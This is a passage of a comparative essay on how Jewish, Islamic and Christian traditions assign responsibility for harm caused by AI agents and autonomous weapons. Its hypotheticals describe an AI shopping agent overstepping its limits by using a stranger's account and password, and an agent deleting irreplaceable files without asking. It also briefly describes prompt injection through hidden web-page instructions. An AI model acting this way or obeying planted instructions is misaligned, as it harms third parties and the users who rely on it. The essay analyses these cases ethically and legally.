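The word "deliberately" makes article 93 stricter than the rule jurists usually apply. A later article requires transgression (ta'addi), going beyond what one is entitled to do. A man who digs a well in a public road without permission has transgressed, even if he hopes no animal will fall in.

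A direct actor does not need full legal capacity to owe compensation. Under the *Majalla*, a child who breaks something pays from his own property. If he has none, the victim waits until he does, and the guardian does not pay. The code also makes a person pay when their voluntary act comes between an earlier cause and the loss. So it matters whether an AI agent's decision counts as a voluntary act. If it does, the user and the developer are only indirect causes, and the victim is never paid because the direct actor can never own anything. If it does not, the agent is either a tool, in which case its user may be the direct actor, or something more like an animal.

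Yunos and colleagues state the rule for combined causes more flexibly and hold responsible whichever party had the dominant effect. They would treat a surgeon who operates a surgical robot unsafely as a direct cause. A manufacturer that supplies no information about likely malfunctions, or a hospital that fails to check the data it enters, is an indirect cause and is liable for its negligence. This rule works reasonably well when a surgeon is guiding the instrument, but it is harder to say whose effect was dominant when an agent has been working unsupervised for hours.

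Separate rules cover liability for property in someone's possession. A thief must replace what he took even if it is lost through no fault of his own, whereas an agent under wakala is a trustee and pays only if he is negligent or exceeds his authority. Suppose a company acts as the user's wakil and a fraudster tricks its software into sending him the user's $800. The company must repay the user if it had ignored a known weakness, but not if it took proper care. This protection applies only against the person who entrusted the property, so the company could not rely on it against a stranger.

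### Harm by animals and by physicians

Article 94 of the Mejelle, the Ottoman civil code, repeats a saying of Muhammad's that injuries inflicted by animals carry no liability. But the code makes an owner pay if he watches his animal destroy something and does not stop it, or if he fails to restrain a known danger, such as a goring ox, after a neighbour has warned him. The Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali schools generally make owners pay for crops that their livestock damage at night, when owners are expected to keep their animals in, but not by day, when farmers are expected to guard their fields.

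Under the Hanafi rule, the owner of the $3,000 system that did $10,000 of damage in an unforeseen way would owe nothing, compared with $3,000 in Jewish law. If he had ignored a warning, he would owe $10,000 under both. The distinction between night and day suggests that liability for AI agents could also depend on whether people would ordinarily expect someone to be watching.

In *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the Islamic research organisation Yaqeen Institute, AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues (2026) prefer to compare developers of generative AI with physicians. People entrusted physicians with their well-being, and jurists held them liable for foreseeable harm. On this view, developers must anticipate risks, build safeguards and pay restitution when harm occurs.

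But jurists also protected careful physicians. Yunos and colleagues cite the Hanafi jurist Ibn Nujaym, who held that a surgeon owes no compensation if he keeps within accepted practice. The same writers argue that a surgeon who operates a robot without a licence should be punished even if the operation succeeds. The *Shulchan Aruch* similarly rules that a physician who practises with a court's permission and makes a mistake does not have to pay in a human court, though he is liable before Heaven. A physician who practises without permission must pay, however expert he is. Few AI developers hold anything like a medical licence, and their field has few settled standards of practice, so the physician's duties would apply to them more easily than his protection would.

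### Developer, deployer and user

Many AI agents reach the user through two companies, a developer that trains the model and a deployer that builds it into a product such as a shopping service. In *From Mishpatim to MobileEye. Who is Responsible?*, written while his responsum was still a draft, Nevins (2019) looked for a precedent with several possible defendants and chose the Talmud's case of a chicken with a string caught on its foot. The string breaks things as the chicken hops about. The Talmud holds a person liable if he tied the string on, and compares the case to a pit that rolls along on the feet of people and animals.

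Nevins was unsure who should be liable for a self-driving car accident, and worried that so many people might have contributed to it that all of them could be exempt. He tentatively answered that the person closest to the action should bear at least part of the cost, and could then sue whoever supplied a defective system. The victim would have to find only one defendant. But if the closest person is an individual user, that user must then sue a large company whose terms of service may limit the claim.

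The case of the chicken and the string is perhaps a better precedent for AI agents than for cars. An outsider can hide instructions on a web page for AI agents that visit the page to read and obey, which security researchers call prompt injection. That outsider is like a person who ties the string to the chicken himself.

An article in the Journal of Islam in Asia (2026) divides responsibility by type of control. It examines the civil code of the United Arab Emirates, which draws partly on fiqh and makes the custodian of a dangerous thing or machine pay for the harm it does. The article treats the manufacturer or programmer as custodian of the machine's make-up, and so liable for its defects, and the user as custodian of its use. If a court cannot separate the two kinds of custody, both parties should be jointly liable. The article finds a robot hard to treat as its owner's employee, because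 an employee is a legal person who can commit a wrong of his own. It concludes that the traditional theories are not enough, partly because custody depends on effective control, which is weaker over an autonomous system.

Grossman finds no technical basis in Jewish law for making an AI's creator pay once the creator has transferred custody to someone else. But companies often run an agent's model on their own servers and can alter it overnight, so it is unclear how much custody they have transferred.

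Grossman reasons that the owner of a future AI with human-level intelligence cannot be liable for the harm it does. He draws on the Mishnah, where the Pharisees explain why a man pays for damage done by his ox but not by his slave. The slave has intelligence, and if his master angered him, he could burn a stranger's heap of grain just to make the master pay. An AI might do the same, Grossman argues. He also sees a powerful argument on the other side, since nobody has an incentive to make AI safe if nobody is liable. Under the slave precedent, owners would owe less as their machines became more intelligent, and a machine, unlike a freed slave, could not pay the debt later.

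| Party | Ground for payment in Jewish law | Ground for payment in Islamic law | Best defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | It created the hazard, or knew of repeated failures | It released a defective system or gave no warning | It had handed the system over |
| Deployer | It keeps the system as an owner keeps an ox | It is the system's custodian, or a negligent trustee | It took proper care |
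| User | He gave the agent dangerous access or ignored a warning | He used it as his tool, or transgressed | He neither controlled nor foresaw the act |

More than one party may fit these descriptions, and a victim may be unable to prove any of them. *Civil Liability for Damages Caused by Autonomous Decisions of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which compares Saudi, French and European Union law, finds that fault-based liability fails when a system's decision does not result from human error. It describes structural similarities between autonomous AI and animals in Islamic law, but treats the custodian's liability as the most workable traditional basis. For Saudi Arabia it proposes joint liability, a presumption of causation that defendants may rebut, compulsory insurance for high-risk systems, and a compensation fund, which can pay the victim before fault is established.

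### What a court cannot collect

In both traditions a person can owe something that no court will make him pay. For example, a man who sends fire with a child answers for the damage only to Heaven. Resh Lakish, citing his teacher Hezekiah, limits this exemption to a man who handed over a glowing coal, which the child then fanned. If he handed over a flame, he must pay. Rabbi Yohanan exempts him even then, because the child's handling did the damage, and makes him pay only if he also supplied the wood, kindling and lamp.

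A rabbi can use this dispute to take account of how much access a user grants an agent. An agent that can only read web pages resembles the coal, because much must still go wrong before anyone is harmed. An agent with a payment card, stored passwords and permission to act without asking has nearly everything it needs to do harm.

For a believer, liability before Heaven is a real debt, and some later authorities wanted the court to tell him that he owed it. The Sefaria sheet claims more broadly that a person who is not technically liable is still answerable to Heaven. But the Talmud's examples are people who did something wrong, such as breaking a fence so that a neighbour's animal could escape, or withholding testimony. They do not include anyone who took every reasonable care.

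AbuTaleb and colleagues describe two similar standards in Islam, responsibility before God and liability that a judge can enforce. They apply these to technology companies, arguing that legal immunity does not make a company ethically innocent. Sometimes the two standards create separate obligations. Yunos and colleagues report that when a person unintentionally and indirectly causes a death, the Shafi'i and Hanbali schools require him to pay blood money to the victim's family and to perform an act of expiation, which he owes to God. The Hanafi and Maliki schools require only the blood money.

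Whether divine liability closes a responsibility gap depends on whether blame or compensation is missing. If a court has excused someone on a technical ground, such as the number of steps between his act and the harm, liability before God still identifies him as the person who should have acted differently, and he may decide to pay. If he does not, the victim gains nothing. Under the rules for eating and trampling, by contrast, the owner must pay even though he may deserve little blame. If no developer, deployer or user could have foreseen or prevented what an agent did, there is nobody for God to blame either, and the gap remains. Companies make the problem worse, because a company has no soul to be judged and each of its engineers may have contributed only a little.

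### The stranger's account

Suppose that in variant C the agent gets its discount by spending $120 of the stranger's store credit, and the shop then closes his account and cancels loyalty points worth $300. The stranger has lost $420, and the user has saved $120.

Who owes the $120 is fairly easy to settle, and a Jewish or Muslim judge could do so without a theory of what the machine is. In the Mishnah, the owner of an animal that eats produce in the street does not pay for the damage, but he does pay for what he saved on fodder. By this reasoning, the user owes the stranger $120 even if he is blameless. The *Majalla* forbids taking another person's property without a lawful reason, so a Muslim judge could also order the user to return the money.

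The $300 is harder to assign because the shop, not the agent, cancelled the points. A rabbi could call the loss grama (indirect damage), and then no court would make the user pay. If the rabbi instead treated the loss like damage by an ox, the agent's owner would owe $150 for a first offence, or the value of the agent if that were less. The owner would owe the full $300 if the agent had a proven record of using other people's accounts. Whether the owner is the user or the company that runs the agent is a separate question.

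Under the *Majalla*, a jurist who regarded the user as an indirect cause would make him pay only if he had committed a transgression. Asking for a cheap laptop is not a transgression, but running the agent on a shared computer full of other people's saved passwords might be, and so might continuing to use it after a warning. The developer would be in a worse position if it had released the model unchanged after its own tests showed the model logging in to strangers' accounts, because it would resemble the man who left his goring ox untied after his neighbours complained. If nobody had any warning and everyone took reasonable care, a judge in either tradition could leave the stranger to bear the $300 loss, unless an insurer or a compensation fund covered it.

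## Christian arguments that responsibility stays with human beings

Christian writers on AI begin with an account of the human person and ask what kind of being can answer for its acts. They think only a person can, so they hold people responsible for what AI agents do. They seldom ask whether software could legally act for someone. Their approach addresses guilt more directly than the law of compensation does.

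The most detailed Catholic version of this argument appears in *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note by two Vatican departments. Much of the note is a reflection on what human beings are, as the American Catholic magazine Commonweal pointed out, though news coverage concentrated on its calls for oversight and regulation.

### Conscience and delegated power

In the note, a moral agent is someone who makes decisions freely and accepts their consequences. He must also be self-aware enough to listen to his conscience. Catholics understand conscience as a judgement of reason by which a person recognises whether a particular act is right or wrong, so a responsible person must be able to grasp good and evil and choose between them.

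The two departments deny that AI can do this, though they accept that it often outperforms people at specialised tasks. They object to defining intelligence by performance, as the Turing test does when it counts a machine as intelligent if people cannot tell its behaviour from a human's. In their view, human intelligence involves the whole person. It combines step-by-step reasoning with a direct grasp of truth and develops through a body, a personal history and relationships with others, whereas AI performs calculations on data. Pope Francis said that a machine makes a technical choice among several possibilities, while human beings can also decide in their hearts. On this view, a shopping agent can rank 40 laptops by price and condition, but it cannot care that buying the cheapest one requires using a stranger's password.

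The departments add that people design AI systems and set their goals, even when a system learns for itself in ways nobody can reconstruct. The developers, producers and managers of these systems are therefore responsible for using them ethically, and so are the users, who remain "ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated".

Francis's successor, Leo XIV (2026), made the same connection in an address on 25 May 2026, saying that decisions about technology "must never be separated from conscience and responsibility". His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on safeguarding the human person in the age of AI, came out that day. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) reports that he signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on labour, which began modern Catholic social teaching. Leo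 XIV presents his encyclical as a contribution to that teaching. Catholic Outlook's *Magnifica Humanitas*, a commentary named after the encyclical, describes the main change since the 2025 note as one of scope and authority.

### From the machine to its user

Even if a machine cannot be responsible for harm, it does not follow that a person is. An avalanche cannot be responsible either, and often nobody is responsible for the damage it does. The Catholic argument therefore depends heavily on the principle that people remain responsible for power they delegate. This principle is plausible because the user of an AI agent chose to start it, whereas usually nobody chooses to start an avalanche.

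The Vatican's wording suits AI that gives advice better than AI that acts. The note describes people who use AI for a task "and follow its results". A doctor who reads a suggested diagnosis and then prescribes a drug makes the final decision. If an agent buys a laptop while its user sleeps, the user has no result to follow until the money is spent. He made his decisions earlier, when he set the budget and chose which accounts the agent could access. The note also calls for accountability at every stage of a decision, which would cover those earlier choices.

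Part of the argument is a demand. The departments write that it is important for ultimate responsibility to rest with human decision-makers, and for people to be able to identify who bears it. A company that arranges its business so that nobody approves what its AI agents buy fails to meet this demand, and it cannot use the resulting confusion about who is responsible as an excuse.

### Aquinas on axes, hounds and clocks

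Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian from whom the Vatican takes its account of intellect and reason, also explained how a person acts through a tool. When a craftsman makes a bed with an axe, he is the principal cause and the axe is an instrumental cause. The axe contributes its sharpness, but it makes a bed only because the craftsman guides it. The bed therefore resembles the plan in his mind, not the axe. A follower of Aquinas could say that an AI agent likewise contributes its skill at finding patterns, but that a purchase it makes is the act of the person who set it to work.

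An axe does not choose what it cuts, so Aquinas's example of a hound chasing a stag is closer to the case of an AI agent. The hound reaches a junction of three roads, sniffs at two, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing, as if it had reasoned by elimination. Aquinas denies that the hound reasons or chooses. He compares its orderly behaviour to the movement of a clock, which owes its order to the reason of the person who made it.

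By this comparison, apparently intelligent behaviour in a machine reflects the intelligence of its maker, which shifts attention from the user to the developer. A clockmaker knows what each wheel is for, but AI developers train a model on vast amounts of data and often cannot explain a particular output. The Vatican acknowledges that AI can produce solutions its programmers did not foresee. Aquinas also recognises living instruments, such as a priest who administers a sacrament on God's behalf but acts by his own will. An AI agent fits neither kind of instrument well, because on the Catholic view it has no will, yet its user does not direct everything it does.

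Aquinas's rule about consequences is easier to apply. If a person foresees that evils may follow from his act and goes ahead, the act is worse. Evils he does not foresee still count against him if they follow from the nature of the act and usually happen, but not if they are accidental and rare. Few shopping agents log in to strangers' accounts on most runs, so a user who had never heard of the problem would probably be innocent in variant C. A developer whose tests had shown it in one run out of ten could not plead that it was rare, because he had foreseen it.

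The Vatican calls AI a tool and a product of human intelligence, but it does not use Aquinas's theory of instruments when it discusses responsibility. Applying Aquinas's examples of the axe and the clock to AI agents is an inference from his work and is not Church teaching.

### Helping another person do wrong

Aquinas also holds that people other than the thief may have to restore stolen property, and he lists nine ways of taking part in a theft, from ordering or advising it to keeping silent about it. The person who orders the theft is its chief mover and owes restitution first, followed by the person who carries it out. Jewish law ordinarily places legal liability on the person who steals at another's request, though the sender shares the guilt. Aquinas's order is easier to apply when software carries out the theft, because the user who ordered it owes the victim restitution whether or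 not the software could have refused.

Aquinas argues that people who fail to prevent a theft owe restitution only if they had a duty to prevent it. Rulers who let thieves prosper owe restitution, for example, because they are paid to keep order. The same reasoning might apply to a company that charges customers for a supervised shopping service but neglects the supervision.

Later theologians, above all Alphonsus Liguori in the eighteenth century, distinguished formal from material cooperation in another's wrongdoing. Formal cooperation means helping while sharing the wrongdoer's intention, which is always wrong. Material cooperation means helping without sharing that intention. It can be permissible if the helper's own act is not wrong in itself and he has a serious enough reason. The more closely his help is connected to the wrong, the stronger that reason must be. In 2020 the Vatican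 used this reasoning to allow Catholics, when no other vaccines were available, to receive COVID-19 vaccines developed with cell lines from aborted foetuses.

A developer who removes a model's safeguards and advertises it to fraudsters cooperates formally in their fraud. One who sells a general-purpose model, knowing that a few customers will misuse it, cooperates at most materially, but must weigh the good the model does against the likely harm and take precautions. An engineer who maintains the company's payment page is further removed from the misuse and needs a less serious reason to continue. The doctrine does not appear in the Vatican's passages on responsibility for AI, although it seems well suited to an industry in which many people contribute to one product.

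The concept of cooperation applies only when somebody else does wrong, and in Catholic teaching a machine cannot do wrong. If a user orders his agent to log in with a stranger's password, he is the wrongdoer and the developer may have cooperated with him. If the agent uses the password and nobody intended or ordered this, there is no wrongdoing for anyone to cooperate in, and a moral theologian would have to look for negligence instead.

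### Subsidiarity

In 1931, Pius XI stated the principle of subsidiarity, which holds that a larger body should not take over what individuals and smaller communities can do for themselves, though it should help them when they need it. The Vatican explicitly applies this principle to AI as a guide to managing the technology at every level of society. According to Catholic Outlook, regulatory decisions should be distributed in the same way. A school could then decide, within national law, how its teachers use AI agents, and would answer for that decision.

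Subsidiarity concerns relations among human communities, so it does not forbid handing a task to software. It might count against letting one developer set the limits on shopping agents for millions of households that could set their own. The Vatican is also worried about the power of a few large AI companies but does not connect this worry with subsidiarity.

### What the image of God implies for machines

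In Genesis, God makes human beings in his own image, a doctrine that Christians call imago Dei. The text does not explain what the image consists of. Åke Elden, a researcher at NLA University College in Norway, describes three main readings in *Epistemic Automation and the Deformation of the Human* (2026).

On the substantive reading, the image of God lies in capacities such as reason, moral agency or creativity. John of Damascus, an eighth-century theologian whom Aquinas followed here, identified it with mind and free will. On this reading, a machine with the right capacities would seem to bear the image too. Elden reports that some theologians have responded to progress in AI by emphasising capacities that are harder to copy, such as consciousness. If they have to revise the list whenever a machine improves, the reading does not provide a very stable boundary between humans and machines.

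On the relational reading, God made human beings for communion with him and with one another. The Swiss Protestant Emil Brunner connected this to responsibility because God addresses human beings and they have to answer him, even if they refuse him. If so, no amount of skill would make an AI system a moral agent. A critic could reply that people already talk to chatbots and grow attached to them. The Vatican responds that AI can only simulate a relationship. However, an outsider has no obvious way to check whether God has addressed a machine.

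The functional reading identifies the image of God with a task, such as caring for the earth as God's steward. Elden notes that this has led some theologians to consider whether artificial systems might share in the task in limited respects. Software that manages irrigation, for example, does some of a steward's work, but doing that work is different from holding the steward's office. In Jesus's parable of the talents, a master leaves money with his servants and later demands an account of it. He tells the servant who buried his share to have at least left it with the bankers. The servant could have delegated the work to them, but he would still have had to account for the money.

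Other theologians prefer to call AI an image of man, imago hominis, because people designed it. The Vatican combines elements of all three readings, describing human beings as rational, as made for relationships, and as stewards of creation. But when it denies that machines are moral agents, it relies mostly on capacities they lack, above all conscience and self-awareness.

### Protestant and Orthodox positions

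In April 2019 the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*, which a group of evangelical leaders had signed. They welcomed AI as a tool that can inform moral decisions, but denied that people can or should cede moral accountability to any present or future form of AI. They said that God will judge only human beings, for their own actions and for those of the tools they create.

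The signatories were more absolute than the Vatican, which writes that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment. Their claim is about whom God will judge, so no improvement in AI could refute it. The claim seems to cover an agent's unexpected purchases as well as intended ones. They did not explain how God would weigh a user's ignorance of what his agent was doing, which is the hard question in most of these cases.

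Newer Protestant statements contain less about delegation. In a 2023 resolution on AI, the Southern Baptist Convention affirmed that human worth does not depend on what people do or contribute. The World Council of Churches, whose members include Protestant and Orthodox churches, warned the same year about unregulated AI development.

In 2020, a commission of theologians working for the Ecumenical Patriarchate of Constantinople produced *For the Life of the World*, a statement of Orthodox social teaching. It describes human beings as made for free and conscious communion with God, which is close to the relational reading. The statement contains no rule about delegating decisions to software.

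Orthodox theologians, including John of Damascus, commonly distinguish the image of God, which everyone has, from the likeness of God, which a person acquires by growing in virtue. If people grow in virtue partly by making difficult judgements, handing those judgements to a machine could deprive them of some of that growth, even when the machine gets the answer right.

### Elden on the person who delegates

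Elden develops this concern in detail, though mainly from Western sources. He thinks theologians have spent too long comparing machines with people and should ask what happens to people who delegate their judgement. He calls this delegation epistemic automation, the systematic transfer of observation, interpretation and evaluation from human beings to computers. Older instruments helped people to know things but mostly left the interpretation to them, while AI does the interpreting as well. For instance, a judge who receives a risk score from a predictive model begins with the model's assessment of the defendant instead of forming his own.

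According to Elden, this damages people's attention, because they look at the machine's representation of a thing instead of the thing itself. It also makes responsibility diffuse and weakens what he calls receptivity, an openness to truth that Christians cultivate by studying scripture and discerning together. He calls these changes deformations because he believes human agency is properly oriented towards truth and goodness.

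Elden's main example is a preacher who relies on AI to write his sermons. The sermons may be well organised and moving. But the preacher used to struggle with the biblical text each week, and that struggle helped to form him as a minister. Now he selects from what the system offers. Elden also borrows the idea of the scapegoat from the French theorist René Girard. People who disagree about a hard case can use an algorithm to settle it, and then none of them has to defend the decision.

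If Elden is right, simply leaving responsibility with the human decision-maker poses a problem. A manager who has approved an agent's proposals for five years may still be answerable for the next one, but he may have become worse at noticing mistakes. The Vatican recognises some of this danger when it warns users against becoming too dependent on AI for their decisions.

Elden argues from philosophy and theology and does not measure whether judges or preachers lose their skills. His claim that a delegated capacity "atrophies, transforms, or is redefined" is broad enough to fit almost any outcome. Delegation can also free people for better work, as when a priest lets software arrange the parish calendar and spends the time visiting the sick. Deciding whether to report a colleague may do a great deal for a person's character, but comparing headphones probably does little.

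He does not want to exclude AI. He suggests that people should engage with a question themselves before using AI, give their own reasons alongside its output, and review doctrinal or pastoral decisions together. A user of an AI agent could follow the first suggestion by writing down what matters to him before the agent starts work.

### Does responsibility require an inner life?

A critic could accept the Vatican's teaching on conscience and still deny that an agent needs a conscience to be answerable for what it does. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that an artificial system can be a source of moral harm without having a mind. People can hold it accountable, in Floridi and Sanders's sense, by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. The treatment of companies seems to support this view. Courts fine companies even though they have no conscience, and the Vatican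 itself wants legal entities to remain accountable for their use of AI.

A Catholic can reply that a company acts through people who do have consciences. John Paul II similarly wrote in 1984 that an institution or a society is not the subject of moral acts and that social sins result from many personal ones. Deleting a faulty model protects people much as closing an unsafe bridge does, but the model does not recognise that it did wrong, and nobody can sensibly forgive it.

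This is a good reply about blame, but it is weaker about practical accountability, which involves recording decisions, explaining them and accepting correction. A machine might do some of these things. The Vatican could concede this without abandoning its argument, because it claims only that "full moral causality" belongs to persons. A machine's partial accountability would then be an additional safeguard and would not excuse its user.

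A further difficulty comes from how the Vatican understands human dignity. It warns against valuing people for their abilities, and insists that an unborn child or an unconscious patient has the same dignity as anyone else. Yet it excludes machines from moral agency because they lack certain abilities. If that is the reason, a future machine might acquire them. If machines are instead excluded because of the kind of thing they are, no test of their behaviour could matter.

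Catholic theologians would probably give the latter reason. The Vatican treats rationality as an intrinsic part of human nature, however well or badly a person uses it. A baby is therefore a rational being even though it cannot reason yet, and a machine is an artefact that only imitates reasoning. The position is consistent, but it will mainly persuade people who already believe that things have such natures.

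### When nobody controls the outcome

Even if only people can be responsible, it may be unfair to blame any of them for what a particular agent did. Much of the evidence for this objection comes from the Vatican, which accepts that no one person can fully oversee the data AI systems rely on, that neural networks make it hard to discover how a system reached its result, and that human control may diminish as systems learn more independently.

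The Vatican's main answer is to require accountability at each stage. One team chose the training data, a manager approved the release, a retailer connected the model to its checkout and a customer gave the model a budget, so each of them controlled something. But their shares of responsibility may be small and may not add up to responsibility for the whole harm, and the Vatican offers no method of dividing responsibility among them.

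Aquinas gives another answer in his discussion of drunkenness. He argues that a drunk man who cannot control what he does is not wholly excused if he was at fault for getting drunk. Similarly, a company that knowingly releases an agent it cannot control is at fault before the agent does anything. This argument works well against a reckless developer, but it does not apply to a customer who reasonably believed the company's assurances, or to a careful developer whose agent fails in a way nobody could have expected.

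For such cases the Vatican has a broader idea of responsibility, which it describes as care for others and "more than simply accounting for results achieved". A person can have this kind of responsibility for a harm he did not cause. In the parable of the Good Samaritan, a traveller who had no part in a robbery takes the beaten victim to an inn, pays the innkeeper and promises to cover any further costs. By this standard, the developer and the user in variant C should help the stranger recover his $300 in loyalty points even if neither was at fault, though the parable would not give a court grounds to make them pay.

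## Decisions that may not be handed to a machine

A non-delegable decision is one that is wrong to hand to a machine even if the machine would decide it well. Jewish, Christian and Muslim authorities apply something like this idea to killing people and to speaking with religious authority. Some other warnings about AI stop applying as the technology improves. For example, a hospital that keeps software away from X-rays because it misses tumours should reconsider once the software misses fewer than the radiologists do.

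All three traditions already recognised duties that nobody can pass to another person. A Jew cannot appoint an agent to put on tefillin (leather boxes containing biblical verses) in his place, because the commandment concerns his own body, and a Muslim cannot appoint a wakil (agent) to say his daily prayers. But killing and religious rulings can be delegated to other people. Soldiers fight on behalf of a state, and most believers leave hard questions of religious law to someone more learned. Anyone who wants to bar machines from these decisions therefore has to explain why another person may make them and software may not.

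### Rulings on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Military planners describe a person who must authorise every use of force as "in the loop", one who can only cancel an attack as "on the loop", and one who learns of it afterwards as "out of the loop". Nevins, who explains these terms in his 2019 responsum, rules that only humans have the right and the responsibility to make life-and-death decisions, and that they must authorise lethal action in war, medicine and transport.

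He would prefer that armies never use autonomous weapons against people, because he doubts that commanders who have them will keep constant control. He accepts systems that attack objects such as missiles or malware. He draws on the Jewish law of the pursuer, under which anyone may kill a person who is chasing another to murder him. But Maimonides holds a rescuer guilty of bloodshed if he kills a pursuer he could have stopped by wounding. The biblical model is David, who spared King Saul while Saul was hunting him.

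Nevins makes one exception to human control in his discussion of self-driving cars. He says people should decide in any life-or-death situation unless waiting for them would itself endanger life. A car about to hit someone has no time to consult its owner, so he sketches rules for it to follow. The car should try to avoid harming anyone, then sacrifice property to save lives, and put its own passengers first if a death is unavoidable. He takes this last rule from Rabbi Akiva, who taught that a traveller in the wilderness with enough water for only one person may drink it himself and leave his companion without.

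Nevins does not repeat the exception in his ruling on weapons. A general could easily stretch it to cover a whole battle, since delay in battle nearly always endangers somebody. Nevins also accepts human approval given in advance for the car, so he needs a reason to refuse it for weapons. He could answer that the car's rules are meant to spare everyone, whereas a weapon's rules are used to select whom to kill.

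Popes have taken a similar position. In June 2024, Francis told the leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being". He asked them to ban lethal autonomous weapons, according to the US bishops' conference news report *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7* (USCCB, 2024). The leaders did not agree to a ban, but PBS reported that they recognised the need for a framework for responsible military use of AI and encouraged states to follow international law.

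Leo XIV went into more detail in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*. USCCB's *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026) quotes him as forbidding people to entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. He wants people to be able to retrace and reconstruct decisions made in war, and he wants responsibility defined at every stage, from the designers of a system to the people who rely on it. He grants that AI can help protect civilians but warns that it can also make leaders more willing to use force and shield them from responsibility. Taken literally, "irreversible" also covers decisions outside war, such as an AI agent's decision to delete the only copy of a family's photographs without asking, though Leo presumably had graver losses in mind.

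Muslim jurists have written less about autonomous weapons, and Saputra and Daipon's Indonesian study, *Autonomous Warfare and Moral Dilemmas*, notes that Islamic legal scholarship has given them limited attention. *The Proliferation of Offensive Autonomous Weapons in Islamic International Humanitarian Law*, a Persian article in a University of Tehran journal, examines the four sources of law that Twelver Shia jurists use. It finds that the Qur'an, the traditions and reason all forbid spreading such weapons. It does not claim support from the fourth source, consensus, because earlier jurists left no explicit text on the question.

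Another Islamic argument is that a machine lacks ahliyya, or legal capacity. Jurists treat jihad as an act of devotion as well as a form of warfare, and a machine cannot worship. On this view, Muslims may not use autonomous weapons to attack, but may perhaps use them in defence. Classical jurists similarly relaxed their requirements when an enemy invaded, making defence a duty for everyone able to fight, including people who ordinarily needed someone's permission. These are scholars' arguments, not fatwas.

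The Islamic test distinguishes attack from defence, while Nevins distinguishes people from objects, so a weapon can pass one test and fail the other. An automatic gun that defends a town by shooting the soldiers who storm it would pass the Islamic test but fail his. A system that destroys an enemy's unmanned radar station in a surprise attack might pass his test and fail the Islamic one, although Nevins also wants people to control every pre-emptive use of force.

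Religious groups have campaigned together despite such differences. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) reports that Christian, Buddhist and Muslim groups joined a statement against "killer robots" in 2023, and that 130 states favour a binding treaty to prohibit or regulate autonomous weapons. States scheduled a meeting in Geneva for November 2026 to consider whether to start negotiating one.

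### Why a person should decide

Leo writes that moral judgement involves conscience, personal responsibility and the recognition of the other as a person. Each gives a separate reason for leaving decisions to kill to humans.

The argument from responsibility is that somebody must be answerable for every killing. Francis wrote in his peace message for 2024 that autonomous weapons "can never be morally responsible subjects" (quoted in Tornielli 2024). Nevins fears that commanders will use such weapons more readily if nobody will hold them personally responsible for the results. Biblical law tied executions to particular people by requiring the witnesses whose testimony condemned a man to strike the first blow (Deuteronomy 17:7), so they could not leave the killing entirely to others.

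The lack of accountability may not be enough reason to keep lethal decisions from machines. Shlomo Brody, an Orthodox rabbi who writes about military ethics, argues in Sapir, an American Jewish journal, that armies can solve that problem, since a law could make the commander who switches on a weapon answer for everything it does. He thinks they cannot solve the lack of an "ethical reckoning" in the machine's own decision. Jewish writers on war draw on several values that can conflict, and he thinks somebody has to weigh them.

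The argument from conscience is that good judgement includes mercy and a sense of context. In the same peace message, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), Francis called a technology without compassion, mercy, morality or forgiveness too perilous to develop unchecked. Two Israeli law professors, Shereshevsky and Shany, make a related argument without relying on religion. In *Programmed to Obey* (2025), they object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons obey the law. In an essay for Oxford's AI ethics institute, they concede that such weapons may one day comply with the law of war, and they stress the importance of choosing not to use force.

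The law of war usually permits a soldier to shoot an enemy soldier but rarely requires it. George Orwell described a half-dressed enemy soldier in the Spanish Civil War who ran across his line of fire, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could lawfully have shot him, but held his fire because he no longer saw him as a Fascist, only as a fellow creature. A machine programmed to attack every lawful target would have shot him.

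In Islamic tradition, Usama ibn Zayd, a companion of Muhammad, was about to kill an enemy when the man declared that there was no god but God. Usama killed him anyway, thinking that he had spoken out of fear. Muhammad rebuked Usama repeatedly and asked whether he had split open the man's heart to find out. The story teaches mercy, but it is awkward for anyone who trusts human judgement over machines, because Usama's judgement led him to kill a man whom a weapon designed always to stop at those words would have spared.

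The remaining argument is that a person has a claim to have another human being decide whether to kill him, whatever the result. *Autonomous Weapons Systems for Policing* (2025), an article on Jewish ethics, argues in terms of dignity that a machine cannot recognise a human being's inherent worth, so people who let it kill treat its victims as objects.

Nadav Berman Shifman, an Israeli scholar whose work Nevins cites, finds this idea in Genesis 9:6, under which whoever sheds human blood, "by man shall his blood be shed". He infers that only a human being may shed human blood. The verse is a rather weak basis for a ban, since its plain subject is the punishment of murderers. Nevins reports that earlier rabbis used the same words to restrict abortion and to ask whether destroying an artificial man is murder. The second half of the verse gives better support, because it bases the rule on God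 having made human beings in his image.

### If machines killed fewer innocent people

Nevins records a serious objection to his own ruling. Soldiers are often frightened, angry or exhausted, and some commit atrocities. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that people have a poor moral record in war and that autonomous weapons could restrain them. Nevins writes that if such weapons came to behave more consistently than soldiers, their use would be "not only permissible but arguably mandatory". He credits the argument to his colleague Yoni Brafman.

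The objection is hard to dismiss in any of the three traditions. In Jewish law, saving a life overrides nearly every other commandment. Muslim jurists have a maxim that when two harms conflict, one should choose the lesser. The Catholic belief in the dignity of every person also requires concern for how many people die.

One reply is that the machines are not good enough. Nevins asks whether an armed robot could reliably tell a soldier pointing a pistol from a child holding an ice cream. He and Tornielli both recall the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported incoming American nuclear missiles. Nevins emphasises that the officer sensed something was wrong and looked for radar confirmation before passing on the alarm. But this reply no longer holds once the sensors and software improve, so it cannot show that the decision may never be delegated.

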